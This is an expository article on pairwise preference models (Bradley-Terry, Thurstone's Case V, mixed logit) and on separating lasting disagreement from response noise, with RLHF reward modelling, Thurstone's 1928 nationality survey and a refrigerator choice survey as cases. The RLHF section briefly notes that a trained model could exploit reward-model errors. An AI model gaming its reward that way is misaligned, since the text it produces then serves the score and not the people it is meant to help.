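# Pairwise human preference comparisons as a noisy reward signal: individual variation and random responses

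## How a choice between two items becomes a number

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two items and says which is better. A single answer carries very little information, but a statistician can use many of them to work out a score for every item. Psychologists, economists and market researchers have done this for about a century, and AI developers now do it too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method in its title, known as RLHF. Developers start with a language model that can already respond to a user's questions. They ask people to compare its answers, then use those judgments to fit a reward model, which is a trained function that gives each answer one score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score well.

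A labeller, the person who compares the two items, may answer the same question differently on different days, which is response noise. Two labellers may also disagree because of lasting differences in what they want from a chatbot, which is individual variation. The usual model has one noise term for both, although it began as a model of one person.

### One person, two answers

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle and gets two answers, a short one (A) and a longer one with safety warnings (B). Each has some lasting worth to her, its utility: u(A) and u(B). When she reads them, other things come in as well, such as her mood or a phrase that happens to catch her eye. So the worth of each answer at that moment is a fixed part plus a random part:

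U(A) = u(A) + ε(A)

U(B) = u(B) + ε(B)

Ana picks the item with the higher total, which makes this a random utility model. Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) describes the same split from the researcher's side, between a part researchers can model and a part they treat as random. "Random" therefore covers anything the researcher did not record, whether or not Ana was wavering.

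A rater chooses A over B when the utility gap d = u(A) − u(B) plus the noise in her judgment is greater than zero. Her probability of choosing A therefore depends only on d and the distribution of the noise.

For the shape, most people in the field take the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below g is exp(−e^(−g)). Nobody looked inside human heads and found Gumbel noise there. Its attraction is that the algebra comes out clean, by a route that *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) sets out. If ε is Gumbel, then e^(−ε) behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens on average once per unit of time. It follows that e^(−U(A)) behaves like a waiting time for an event with rate e^(u(A)), and the same goes for B. A higher total utility means a shorter wait, so Ana's choice becomes a race between two alarm clocks. The chance that A's clock rings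 first is A's rate divided by the sum of the rates:

P(A over B) = e^(u(A)) / (e^(u(A)) + e^(u(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and the expression on the right is the logistic function of d, usually written σ(d). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Normally distributed noise leads instead to the model of L. L. Thurstone, a psychologist who worked on such comparisons in the 1920s. The cumulative normal curve replaces the logistic curve, which changes the probabilities very little. When both kinds of noise have the same variance, the chance of choosing A is as follows.

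| Utility gap d | Gumbel noise (Bradley-Terry) | Normal noise (Thurstone) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |

It would take a great many answers to tell those columns apart, and the shape hardly matters if the only aim is to put items in order. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) covers a broad family of noise distributions that includes the normal and the logistic. For all of them, a person chooses A more than half the time exactly when u(A) is the larger utility. The distances between items, however, depend on the curve that turns percentages back into gaps.

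### Why the noise is useful

How often a person wavers between two items is a measure of how close the items are in value. Without noise, Ana would choose A every time, whether A was slightly better or much better, so three answers worth 0, 1 and 2 to her would produce the same data as three answers worth 0, 1 and 10. With Gumbel noise, she chooses the best answer over the middle one 73% of the time in the first set and almost always in the second.

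Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, given unlimited data, comparisons with logistic noise narrow down the reward function further than error-free comparisons do, because error-free comparisons reveal only how the items rank. *Human irrationality* (2021) contains a stronger result, that choices with this kind of noise can be arbitrarily more informative about a person's reward than perfectly rational choices. Both results require the analyst to know the form of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that theirs depends very heavily on it.

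*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues against trusting the distances between Bradley-Terry scores, using two examples. In the first, two answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People choose the better answer close to 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements the same size, even though the medical error matters far more.

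The noise may not be the same size in every comparison. When two answers differ by one misspelt word, mood and attention have almost no effect on the choice, so a tiny gap is enough to decide it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a model in which the noise can be larger for some prompts than for others, and the chance of choosing A is σ(gap ÷ noise scale). A gap of 0.05 with a noise scale of 0.01 gives 99.3%, as does a gap of 5 with a noise scale of 1. The choices therefore determine the ratio of the gap to the noise scale, but not the size of either.

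*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* also raises a more mundane difficulty. Real datasets usually hold just one comparison for each pair of answers, so there is no way to measure how often people prefer one answer to the other. A reward model has to infer that frequency from labels on other, similar pairs. This may work well, but the distance it assigns between the two answers then depends partly on which pairs it treats as similar.

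### What more data cannot settle

Even when every assumption holds, choice probabilities cannot determine the zero point or the scale of Ana's utilities. Batley (2007), in *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*, describes these as two redundant degrees of freedom. Adding 100 to the utility of every answer changes no choice probability, because the formula uses only differences in utility. A score of 3 therefore does not mean that an answer is good. Multiplying the utilities and the noise by the same positive number also leaves every choice probability unchanged.

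The scale is easier to discuss with one more symbol. Analysts often write the Bradley-Terry model as

P(A over B) = σ(β × d)

where β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly utility governs the choice. At β = 0 Ana is tossing a coin, and as β grows she approaches the labeller who never errs. A person with a gap of 2 and β = 1 chooses A 88% of the time, and so does a person with a gap of 1 and β = 2. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it. Here the product of β and the gap is identifiable, while β and the gap are not.

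Analysts usually handle this by convention. They set β to 1, or standardise the variance of the noise, which Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, give as the common approach. This is harmless for Ana alone, since doubling all her utilities does not change which answer is best for her, but it causes problems when her utilities are combined with Ben's. If Ana's answers are steadier than Ben's, she may care more about the difference or just read more carefully, and we cannot tell which from the comparisons. Averaging an answer's utility across people therefore requires an assumption about this, usually that β is the same for everyone.

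### From one person to many

The economists who first wrote down the random utility model, around 1960, meant it to describe one person facing the same choice repeatedly. According to Batley, Daniel McFadden recast it in the late 1960s as a model of a population in which each person chooses. He did so for practical reasons, since economists were more interested in markets than in individuals and had data to match. Batley finds the shift fairly innocuous as theory. It matters more when interpreting noisy labels, because the random term now includes differences between people as well as each person's own inconsistency. Machine learning inherited the later version, and Koyejo notes that most applications pool the model across individuals.

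A more careful description has two random steps. The first draws a person from the population, whose utilities for the two answers determine their probability of choosing A. The second draws that person's choice, which is A with that probability. The pooled choice rate, the share of all choices that favour A, is the average of the individual probabilities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this setup, with a separate Bradley-Terry model for each labeller.

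Take a population in which 60% of people choose A with probability 0.9 and the other 40% choose A with probability 0.1. The pooled rate is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

A population of identical people who each choose A with probability 0.58 also has a pooled rate of 0.58. None of these people has much of a view, whereas nearly everyone in the first population has a firm view and the views conflict.

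The variance of the labels shows what went missing. Code a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0. With a pooled rate of 0.58, the variance of a label is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436, whatever the population looks like underneath. In the split population part of this comes from chance within each person. Someone who chooses A with probability 0.9 has a label variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and someone at 0.1 has the same, so the within-person part is 0.09. The rest is the spread of the individual probabilities around 0.58:

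0.6 × (0.9 − 0.58)² + 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.58)² = 0.1536

Nearly two thirds of what looks like noise in this population is lasting disagreement. The same total can split in other ways.

| Population | Pooled rate | Variance within people | Variance between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.2436 | 0 |
| 60% choose A with probability 0.9, 40% with 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.1536 |
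| 58% always choose A, 42% always choose B | 0.58 | 0 | 0.2436 |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that, for any one question, anonymous comparisons (those with no record of which answers came from the same person) determine only the pooled rate. The between-person variance can be anywhere from zero to the maximum in the last row. (They code labels as +1 and −1, which makes every variance four times as large.) Any procedure that uses anonymous answers to tell apart two populations with the same pooled rate will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of them, however many answers it has.

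The other questions in a dataset help little if the answers are anonymous. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) makes this point about chatbot users. Many comparisons from one set of utilities would recover those utilities, except for the missing zero point. But the users are unlabeled and may each supply only one comparison, so it is impossible to sort them into groups and estimate a reward for each.

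Pooled rates on several pairs sometimes show that identical Bradley-Terry choosers could not have produced them. Suppose people fall into three equal groups and never err. One group ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Dong and colleagues use these same rates to show that no single score per answer can fit, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Rates without such a cycle can still come from people who differ, as in the 60/40 population.

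### Fitting the reward model

Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood: they look for the scores under which the observed labels would have been most probable. For a prompt x, call the answer the labeller chose c and the one the labeller rejected r. The Bradley-Terry probability of that label is σ(R(x, c) − R(x, r)), where R is the reward model's score. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the loss for one comparison:

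loss = −log σ(R(x, c) − R(x, r))

Training adjusts R to minimize the average of this loss over the dataset. The loss is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen answer is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it is behind by 2, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Lambert explains that in practice R is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and that developers usually pass through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

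The formula has no term for who gave the label, and no β, which amounts to setting β = 1 for everybody. With labels from the 60/40 population, the loss is smallest when σ(R(A) − R(B)) = 0.58, which is a reward gap of 0.32. Labels from the identical population give the same gap. If β really is 1 for everyone in the 60/40 population, the majority have a utility gap of 2.2 in favour of A and the minority have one of 2.2 in favour of B, so the average is 0.44 in favour of A, which is larger than the fitted 0.32. The two numbers differ because the logistic function is nonlinear, so averaging people's probabilities and then converting to a gap gives a different result from averaging their gaps. With the cyclic population and equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

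The last step uses R as the thing to maximise. (Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes.) A language model that chased the score alone could drift into strange text that exploits the reward model's errors. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the standard objective with a brake on it:

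maximise: average reward − λ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities over answers have moved, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on that distance. The missing zero point doesn't matter here, because adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answers to favour. The missing scale matters little, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, which developers tune anyway.

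The loss of information about individual people is harder to make up for. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers to a prompt and the starting model gives each half the time. The objective is then highest when the odds of A over B are e^(0.32/λ). With λ = 0.1, that is about 25 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 96% of the time. If everyone leans slightly towards A, few users will mind. But in the 60/40 population, the four users in ten who would choose B nine times out of ten now almost never see it.

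## A 1928 survey of students' preferences between nationalities

In the 1920s, long before machine learning, Thurstone adopted the practice of treating a crowd's answers as if they came from one person whose preferences varied. He wrote down the assumptions this required, then tried it on a question where he expected them to hold less well.

The survey grew out of a teaching problem. When Thurstone started to teach psychological measurement at the University of Chicago in 1924, a standard exercise was to find the smallest difference in weight that a person could detect by lifting two objects. In his autobiographical essay, *L. L. Thurstone*, he wrote that one could hardly worry about anything more trivial. He instead gave people pairs of criminal offences and asked which was more serious, then pairs of nationalities and asked which they would rather associate with. The existing theory could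 not account for answers like these, so he wrote a new one.

### The law of comparative judgment

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone assumes that an item makes a slightly different impression each time a person looks at it. A sample of handwriting may seem excellent one time and merely good the next. The most common impression determines the item's score on the scale, which corresponds to the utility u(A), and the fluctuation around it corresponds to the random term ε(A). So far this is the random utility model for one person, but Thurstone's version is more general in two ways.

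Each item has its own spread, the standard deviation of the impressions it makes, which Thurstone called "discriminal dispersion". *Psychophysical Analysis*, his companion paper from the same year, gives the example of a handwriting sample in German script. The script might provoke prejudices unrelated to the handwriting, so impressions of the sample would vary more than impressions of an ordinary one.

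The two impressions in a comparison may also be correlated. A person in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both samples, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast can make it negative, since an unusually good sample can make the other look worse.

The person chooses A whenever A makes the better impression at that moment. If both impressions follow normal curves, so does the difference between them. Its mean is u(A) − u(B) and its variance is σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB, where σA and σB are the two spreads and r is the correlation. Now let x be the point on a standard normal curve that matches the proportion of choices for A, so that 50% gives x = 0, 84% gives x = 1 and 98% gives x = 2. The full law is then

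u(A) − u(B) = x × √(σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB)

The equation converts a percentage into a distance that depends on the spreads and the correlation. If a person chooses A 84% of the time and both spreads are 1, the distance between the items is 1.41 when the impressions are uncorrelated, 1.00 when their correlation r is 0.5, and 1.73 when r is −0.5.

In this form the law has too many unknowns, because every pair of items could have its own correlation. Thurstone therefore assumed that r was the same for every pair. With n items there are then 2n − 1 unknowns (one item supplies the zero point and the unit) and n(n − 1)/2 observed proportions. At least five items are needed, which give nine unknowns and ten proportions.

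### From one observer to a group

So far, a single observer has judged each pair often enough to produce a proportion, perhaps several hundred times. Thurstone called this Case I. It is practical for lifted weights, but nobody will say several hundred times which of two nationalities they prefer, and they would soon be repeating their earlier answers from memory. In Case II, each member of a group judges each pair once, and the proportion of the group that chooses A replaces the proportion of one person's choices in the equation.

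That step needs an assumption that Case I does not. For a single observer, Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing of items that makes the observer's impressions follow a normal curve, so he did not have to assume that they do. Whether a group's impressions follow a normal curve depends on how its members differ from one another, so he had to assume it. Thurstone thought the assumption probably safe for weights and less certain for handwriting or English compositions. He was willing to make it in practice as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

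The spread measures one person's inconsistency in Case I, but in Case II it also includes lasting differences between people. If both are normally distributed and independent, the squared spread is the sum of their variances, and the equation contains only this total.

Thurstone's remaining cases simplify the arithmetic, which people then did by hand.

| Case | Who answers | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
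| I | One person, each pair many times | The correlation r is the same for every pair |
| II | Many people, each pair once | Impressions are normally distributed across the group |
| III | As in Case II | r is zero |
| IV | As in Case II | The spreads differ only a little, which makes the equation approximately linear |
| V | As in Case II | All the spreads are equal |

In Case III the distance is x × √(σA² + σB²), and each item keeps its own spread. In Case V the common spread becomes the unit of measurement, and the law shrinks to

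u(A) − u(B) = 1.414 × x

Case V does not require the correlations to be zero. In *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, Mosteller (1951) derived its solution assuming only that they are equal. An equal correlation changes every distance by the same factor, so it affects only the unit of the scale. Equal spreads are a stronger assumption, and Thurstone warned against making it without an experimental test.

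Case V is still in use. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) adopts it for judgments of quality, such as how badly blur has damaged an image. The guide states explicitly that a single normal distribution covers variation both within and between observers.

### The questionnaire

Thurstone, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), describes the survey as a rather severe test of the law. He gave a questionnaire to 239 undergraduates at the University of Chicago and deliberately kept the group mixed. If Case V held for this group, it would presumably hold for a more uniform one. At least 40% of the students' parents and grandparents were born abroad. Of the students, 64% were Protestant, 15% Jewish and 10% Catholic.

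The questionnaire paired each of 21 groups with every other, making 210 pairs. For each pair, students had to underline the group they would rather associate with, guessing if they could not decide. According to the instructions, two groups that were about equally well liked would receive about the same number of underlinings across all the papers. The questionnaire also repeated 21 of these pairs, with each group appearing in two of the repeats. These were scattered through the list so that students would have little chance to recall their first answer.

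The list mixed countries with ethnic and religious groups and used the labels of the time. The scores record the prejudices of some students in Chicago in the 1920s. Thurstone himself noted that the rank order described these undergraduates and would vary from one set of people to another.

For example, 89.8% of the students preferred to associate with Americans rather than with the English. On a normal curve, 0.898 corresponds to 1.27 standard deviations, and multiplying by 1.414 gives a distance of about 1.80. The unit is the spread that Case V assumes for every group on the list.

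Thurstone did not rely on the direct comparison alone. Any third group k also provides an estimate of the distance between A and B, because the distance from A to k minus the distance from B to k must equal the distance from A to B. In Case V this means

u(A) − u(B) = 1.414 × (xAk − xBk)

where xAk and xBk come from the proportions preferring A to k and B to k. He averaged over all the usable third groups and left out proportions above 0.97 or below 0.03, which a handful of students could shift a long way on the scale. The distance between Germans and Swedes, for example, came out at 0.35 from sixteen such differences. A least-squares solution would have used all the data at once, but it meant solving twenty simultaneous equations, which he considered out of the question. His research assistant, Annette McBroom, did all the calculations.

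### How well the scores fitted

With Americans set at zero, the survey produced twenty other scores. Thurstone used the equation in reverse to predict all 210 proportions from the scores, then compared the predictions with the students' actual choices. The average error was 0.030, or three percentage points. He compared this with the repeated pairs, where the group's two proportions differed by 0.019 on average. He concluded that the method fitted the data with surprising accuracy, since instability in the proportions explained part of the error.

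This is a good result, since twenty numbers reproduced 210 proportions to within a few points for a group chosen to be a hard test. But the comparison with the repeats makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because a difference between two observed proportions contains chance error from both. If those errors are independent, a single proportion is off by only about 0.013 on average, so more of the 0.030 must come from the model than the comparison suggests.

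The errors were also uneven, with the largest average for any group, 0.06, in comparisons involving Jewish people. Thurstone pointed out that 15% of the students were Jewish and that prejudice against Jews was common among the others. He suspected that attitudes toward Jews were far from normally distributed and might even have two peaks. Alternatively, he suggested, they might have a single peak much wider than those for the other groups. Either would violate the assumptions of Case V, and a distribution with two peaks is the kind of split he had warned about the year before.

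If he was right about the two peaks, the error is surprisingly small. A sharp division over an item raised its average error from three percentage points to six, so a milder division could easily go unnoticed.

### Giving the divided item its own spread

Thurstone returned to the problem in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932), using answers from 250 pupils at a Chicago high school who compared thirteen groups in 78 pairs. He fitted the answers under Case V and then under Case III. Under Case V, Canadians scored 0.97 and Spaniards −0.35. Dividing the distance of 1.32 by 1.414 gives x = 0.935, so the model predicts that 82.5% of pupils would prefer Canadians to Spaniards. The actual figure was 79.9%. The average error over all pairs was 0.0355, and the group with the largest average error was again Jewish people, at 0.058.

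For Case III, Thurstone needed an estimate of each item's spread. When an item has a wide spread, its impressions overlap with those of every other item, which keeps its proportions closer to 50% and its x-values closer together. He therefore estimated each item's spread from the scatter of its x-values. The average error fell to 0.0249, and the group with the largest error under Case V had the widest spread. A much later reward model for chatbot answers also gives each item its own spread.

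Case III has twelve more adjustable numbers than Case V here, which may account for some of the improvement. Thurstone also warned that his estimates of the spreads were rough. But the same item was out of line in both surveys, and Mosteller found, in the second part of the *Remarks*, that if one item's spread is unusual and the rest are equal, Case V spaces the other items properly but puts the unusual one in the wrong place. An item that divides people can therefore get a misleading score.

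Thurstone took the wide spread to mean that the pupils differed more in their attitudes towards this group than towards the others. That is very plausible, given what he knew about the city and the period, but the spread alone cannot prove it, because it could also come from pupils who all felt much the same but were all unusually unsure.

An example in Thurstone's autobiographical essay shows that the distinction matters in practice. Two political candidates are equally popular on average, but people either love or hate one of them and have no strong feelings about the other. In a two-way contest, they split the vote. The divisive candidate can win by bringing in a third candidate, even a less popular one, as long as opinions of the three are not too closely related. The newcomer takes votes mostly from the milder rival, because the divisive candidate's supporters are too devoted to switch.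 Average popularity alone would not predict this result.

### Why a good fit proves less than it seems to

Even a perfect fit would not confirm the assumptions of Case V. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, gives an example with three items and two sets of assumptions about their impressions. In one, every impression has a variance of 1 and there are no correlations, as in Case V. In the other, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, with a covariance of 0.125 between the first and second items and 0.375 between the second and third. The difference between the first two then has variance

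0.75 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.125 = 2

and the other two differences also have a variance of 2. Case V gives 1 + 1 = 2 for every pair. Choices depend only on differences, so for the same average scores the two sets of assumptions predict exactly the same answers, however much data anyone collects.

Mosteller later devised a significance test for Case V, but it is too lenient for a survey like Thurstone's. Bock, in *Remarks on the Test of Significance for the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1958), attributes this to lasting differences between people. If a sample happens to contain a few too many people who favor Swedes, every proportion involving Swedes shifts in the same direction, and the model fits the shift by giving Swedes a higher score. The remaining errors are smaller than they would be if the errors in each proportion were independent, as the test assumes. The test therefore tends to accept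 Case V when it should not.

### Wavering students or settled opinions

In the survey, 89.8% of students preferred Americans to the English. Like any pooled choice rate, this figure could come from individual students wavering, settled disagreement between students, or both. Case V puts the two nationalities 1.80 apart whatever the cause.

Each student answered the repeated pairs twice, but Thurstone compared only the group's totals. The figure of 0.019 therefore shows that the group's proportions were stable from one part of the questionnaire to another, but not how consistent individual students were. If twenty students switched from A to B on the second occasion and twenty others switched from B to A, the proportion would stay the same, although forty of the 239 had changed their answer.

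Students who decided afresh every time could have produced an average difference as small as about 0.019. Two independent sets of 239 answers differ by chance by an average of 0.022 for a pair that splits 90 to 10, and 0.036 for an evenly split pair. If no student ever changed an answer, the difference is zero for any pair. An average of 0.019 is therefore compatible with many changed answers if most of the repeated pairs were lopsided, but with far fewer if they were close.

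This ambiguity undermines Thurstone's proposal to use the range of a group's scores as a measure of its tolerance. The Chicago students' scores covered nearly six units, and he reasoned that a group whose scores covered only three would be more international in its outlook, because its proportions would stay nearer to 50%. That works if proportions near 50% mean that individuals have no strong preferences. But two camps of equal size with exactly opposite rankings would also produce 50% on every pair, so the group would be rated as tolerant as possible even if its members were strongly prejudiced.

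Each completed questionnaire recorded one student's 231 answers, including 21 pairs answered twice. Later labelling designs use this kind of evidence to measure lasting disagreement. Thurstone added up the answers before analysing them, so his table of proportions did not show which student gave which answer.

Analysts can learn about consistency without repeating questions if they keep each person's answers together. *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data* (Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt, 2005) analyses a survey in which 294 Spanish students compared seven small cars in all 21 pairs, once each. In the model, every student has a lasting utility for each car, and a separate error is added to every answer. Without these errors, each student's answers would form a consistent ranking. If a student chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, then under this model error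 must have changed at least one of those answers, so the frequency of such patterns helps analysts estimate the size of the random error.

For the Citroën AX against the Volkswagen Polo, the estimated variance was 2 from lasting differences in taste and 0.29 from random error. About seven eighths of the variation was therefore stable disagreement between students, which Case V would have treated as the same kind of noise as random error. These differences were stable only over the length of a questionnaire, and the split assumes that errors are independent from one answer to the next. The same data were also inconsistent with Case III's assumption of unrelated impressions, because students who liked one car tended to like certain others.

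## Household choice surveys with several answers from each person

Economists who estimate demand for products also analyze each person's answers together. Their usual model, mixed logit, separates lasting differences in taste between customers from random variation in each answer. Two pairs of researchers introduced it in 1980 in studies of the car market, using overall market shares. By the 1990s, computers were fast enough to fit it to individual choices. *Mixed Logit With Repeated Choices* (Revelt and Train, 1998) did this for households choosing between appliances of different efficiency.

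### The refrigerator survey

Southern California Edison, an electricity company, paid rebates to customers who bought efficient refrigerators, and Revelt and Train wanted to know whether cheap loans would work better. Their earlier conference paper, *Incentives for Appliance Efficiency in a Competitive Energy Environment*, gives the design and the estimates reported here. Each of 401 customers answered twelve questions that asked them to choose between a standard refrigerator and an efficient one, given the price and running cost of both. The efficient one came with a rebate, a loan or no incentive. Customers then answered up to four more questions, each with three efficient refrigerators to choose from: one with a rebate, one with a loan and one with no incentive. They gave 6,081 answers in total, about fifteen per person.

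Because the survey described each refrigerator by its features, its utility could be a weighted sum:

u = w₁ × price + w₂ × yearly savings + w₃ × interest rate + …

The weights represent the customer's tastes, so someone who cares a lot about running costs has a large w₂. Thurstone gave every item its own score, so an answer about Germans and Swedes revealed little about anyone's view of the Spanish. In this model, every answer is evidence about the same few weights, so researchers can measure a customer's consistency without repeating a question.

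### Tastes that last and noise that does not

Mixed logit models a customer's answers in two steps. First, it draws the customer's weights w at random from a population distribution f(w), and the customer keeps these weights for the whole questionnaire. Revelt and Train used a separate normal distribution for each weight that varied. Then, at every question, the model adds new Gumbel noise to each refrigerator's utility, and the customer picks the refrigerator with the highest total utility.

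If we knew a customer's weights, the probability of each answer would follow the logit formula. (With three options, it is e^u for the chosen one divided by the sum of e^u over all three.) Since the noise is independent from question to question, the probability of all T answers is a product:

S(w) = L₁(w) × L₂(w) × … × L_T(w)

Nobody observes w, so the probability of the customer's answers is the average of this product over the population:

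P = ∫ S(w) f(w) dw

Maximum likelihood then gives the means and spreads of f(w).

No formula solves this integral, so a computer approximates it. The program starts with trial values for the means and spreads, draws 500 sets of weights from the resulting distribution, calculates S(w) for one customer's answers with each set, and averages the results. It does this for all 401 customers, adds up the logarithms of their averages, and adjusts the means and spreads until the total stops rising. Each average is unbiased for any number of draws, but its logarithm tends to be too low. Revelt and Train judged that 500 draws made this bias negligible.

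### Why the product matters

The product is inside the integral, so the model multiplies each person's probabilities together before averaging over people. The three populations from the first section show why this order matters. In each of them, 58% of answers favour A. Suppose everyone answers the question twice, with independent noise each time.

| Population | A both times | One of each | B both times |
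|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.58 | 33.6% | 48.7% | 17.6% |
| 60% choose A with probability 0.9, 40% with 0.1 | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| 58% always choose A, 42% always choose B | 58% | 0% | 42% |

In the second row, for example, the chance of A both times is 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.49. The three populations are therefore easy to distinguish by their pairs of answers. The variance within people is exactly half the share in the middle column, so in this row it is 0.18 ÷ 2 = 0.09, as calculated earlier.

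If the two answers came from two different people, each answer would have the average probability, 0.58, of being A. The chance of two As would then be 0.58 × 0.58 = 33.6% in every population, and all three rows would look like the first.

Mixed logit is still identifiable in theory with one answer per person. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) explain in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* that this is only because a mixture of normal and Gumbel noise may fit the answers slightly better than Gumbel noise alone. They cite an earlier finding by Harris and Keane that the likelihood is extremely flat in this case, so very different amounts of lasting variation fit the answers almost equally well. Software will still produce an estimate, but it depends mostly on the assumed shapes of the distributions.

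### What the customers wanted

Revelt and Train gave every customer the same price weight, −1.23 per hundred dollars, and let the other weights vary. Dividing one of those other weights by the price weight and changing the sign gives the amount a customer would pay, in hundreds of dollars.

| Improvement | Average willingness to pay | Standard deviation across customers |
|---|---|---|
| $1 less in yearly running costs | $2.46 | $1.81 |
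| $1 more of the price covered by a loan | $0.32 | $0.40 |
| One percentage point off the loan's interest rate | $39 | $36 |

The differences between people are nearly as large as the averages, or larger. For example, the rebate itself, apart from the money it saves, had an average weight of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, but a standard deviation of 1.30. Revelt and Train suggest that some customers took a rebate as a sign that the company believed its own claims about savings, while others suspected that the appliance would not sell without one.

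Suppose two efficient refrigerators have the same running costs and the same final price, but only one comes with a rebate. Customers overall would choose the one with the rebate about 50% of the time. A customer whose weight on rebates is one standard deviation above the average would choose it 79% of the time, and one a standard deviation below would choose it 22% of the time. By these estimates, about a quarter of the variance in the answers would come from lasting disagreement between customers. A model with one weight for everybody would estimate that the rebate itself has about zero effect on every customer's choice.

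The normal distributions are harder to believe in their tails. They imply that 9% of customers dislike savings on running costs. Revelt and Train allow that this might be real, since people who distrust the company might become more suspicious the more it promises. But the distributions also imply that about 14% of customers would prefer to pay a higher interest rate on the same loan. This is surely a product of assuming a normal distribution, which has to give some customers a preference with the wrong sign if it is wide enough to fit the differences between them.

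A wish to please the interviewer can last for a whole questionnaire, and mixed logit then treats it as taste. Customers chose efficient refrigerators more readily than price and savings could explain, and an estimated 88% of them valued efficiency for its own sake. Revelt and Train thought this was largely an artefact of the survey, perhaps because people wanted the interviewer to think well of them. When they adjusted the model to match refrigerators that customers had actually bought, the average preference for efficiency fell considerably.

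### How much the model can imitate

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. Mixed logit owes much of its popularity to this theorem, which extends to sequences of choices. The population distribution can be a smooth curve or a few groups with different tastes. Three such groups can reproduce the cyclic majorities from the first section, which a model with a single score per item cannot fit.

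The theorem guarantees that a suitable distribution of tastes exists, but it does not specify the distribution or how complicated it has to be, and the data may not identify it. Fiebig and colleagues complain that practitioners widely take the result to mean that normally distributed tastes can approximate anything, which is false.

The proof also gives some reason for caution about reading the fitted weights as tastes. McFadden and Train approximate the true utilities with a polynomial, put all the original randomness into its weights, and add a little Gumbel noise. For a single choice, a passing whim in the true model can therefore appear as a "taste" in the approximation. The choice probabilities are still right, but the approximation may misstate how much of the randomness is lasting taste and how much is momentary noise.

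### People who differ in how random they are

So far we have assumed that everyone's answers are equally noisy, but some people may answer more erratically than others. Economists call this difference scale heterogeneity. In the terms of the first section, each person has their own inverse temperature β, and their choices depend on the weights β × w.

Suppose Ana and Ben have the same w, but Ana's β is 2 and Ben's is 0.5. When two items differ in utility by 1, Ana chooses the better one 88% of the time and Ben 62%. Both favor the same item in every question, but Ben is less reliable. If people differed only in β, they would all agree on which item is better.

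Fiebig and colleagues built a model in which people differ in both tastes and scale. The model draws each person's scale, β, from a log-normal distribution, which keeps it positive. Differences in scale add only one parameter, the spread of β, while correlated normal tastes over ten features require 55 variances and covariances.

Fiebig and colleagues tried the combined model on ten surveys about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. On two measures of fit that penalise extra parameters, a model with scale differences beat ordinary mixed logit with normal tastes in every survey. The combined model fit best in seven surveys, and a model with scale differences but no other variation in the feature weights fit best in three. The combined model did better with people who decided almost entirely on one feature and with people whose answers looked close to random.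 Scale differences seemed to matter more for medical tests and phones than for pizza. This might mean that complicated choices bring out differences in how well people cope, but Fiebig and colleagues call this hypothesis preliminary.

### Can scale be told apart from taste?

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, argue that differences in scale cannot be separated from other sources of correlation between weights. A person's choices depend only on the product of their scale β and their weights w. If β varies between people, all the estimated weights rise and fall together, so differences in scale show up as correlations between weights. But tastes can be correlated for other reasons. Customers who responded strongly to rebates also tended to respond strongly to attractive loans. Some people might also hate borrowing and therefore prefer rebates, which would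 lower the correlation. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, the answers don't show how much of it comes from each source.

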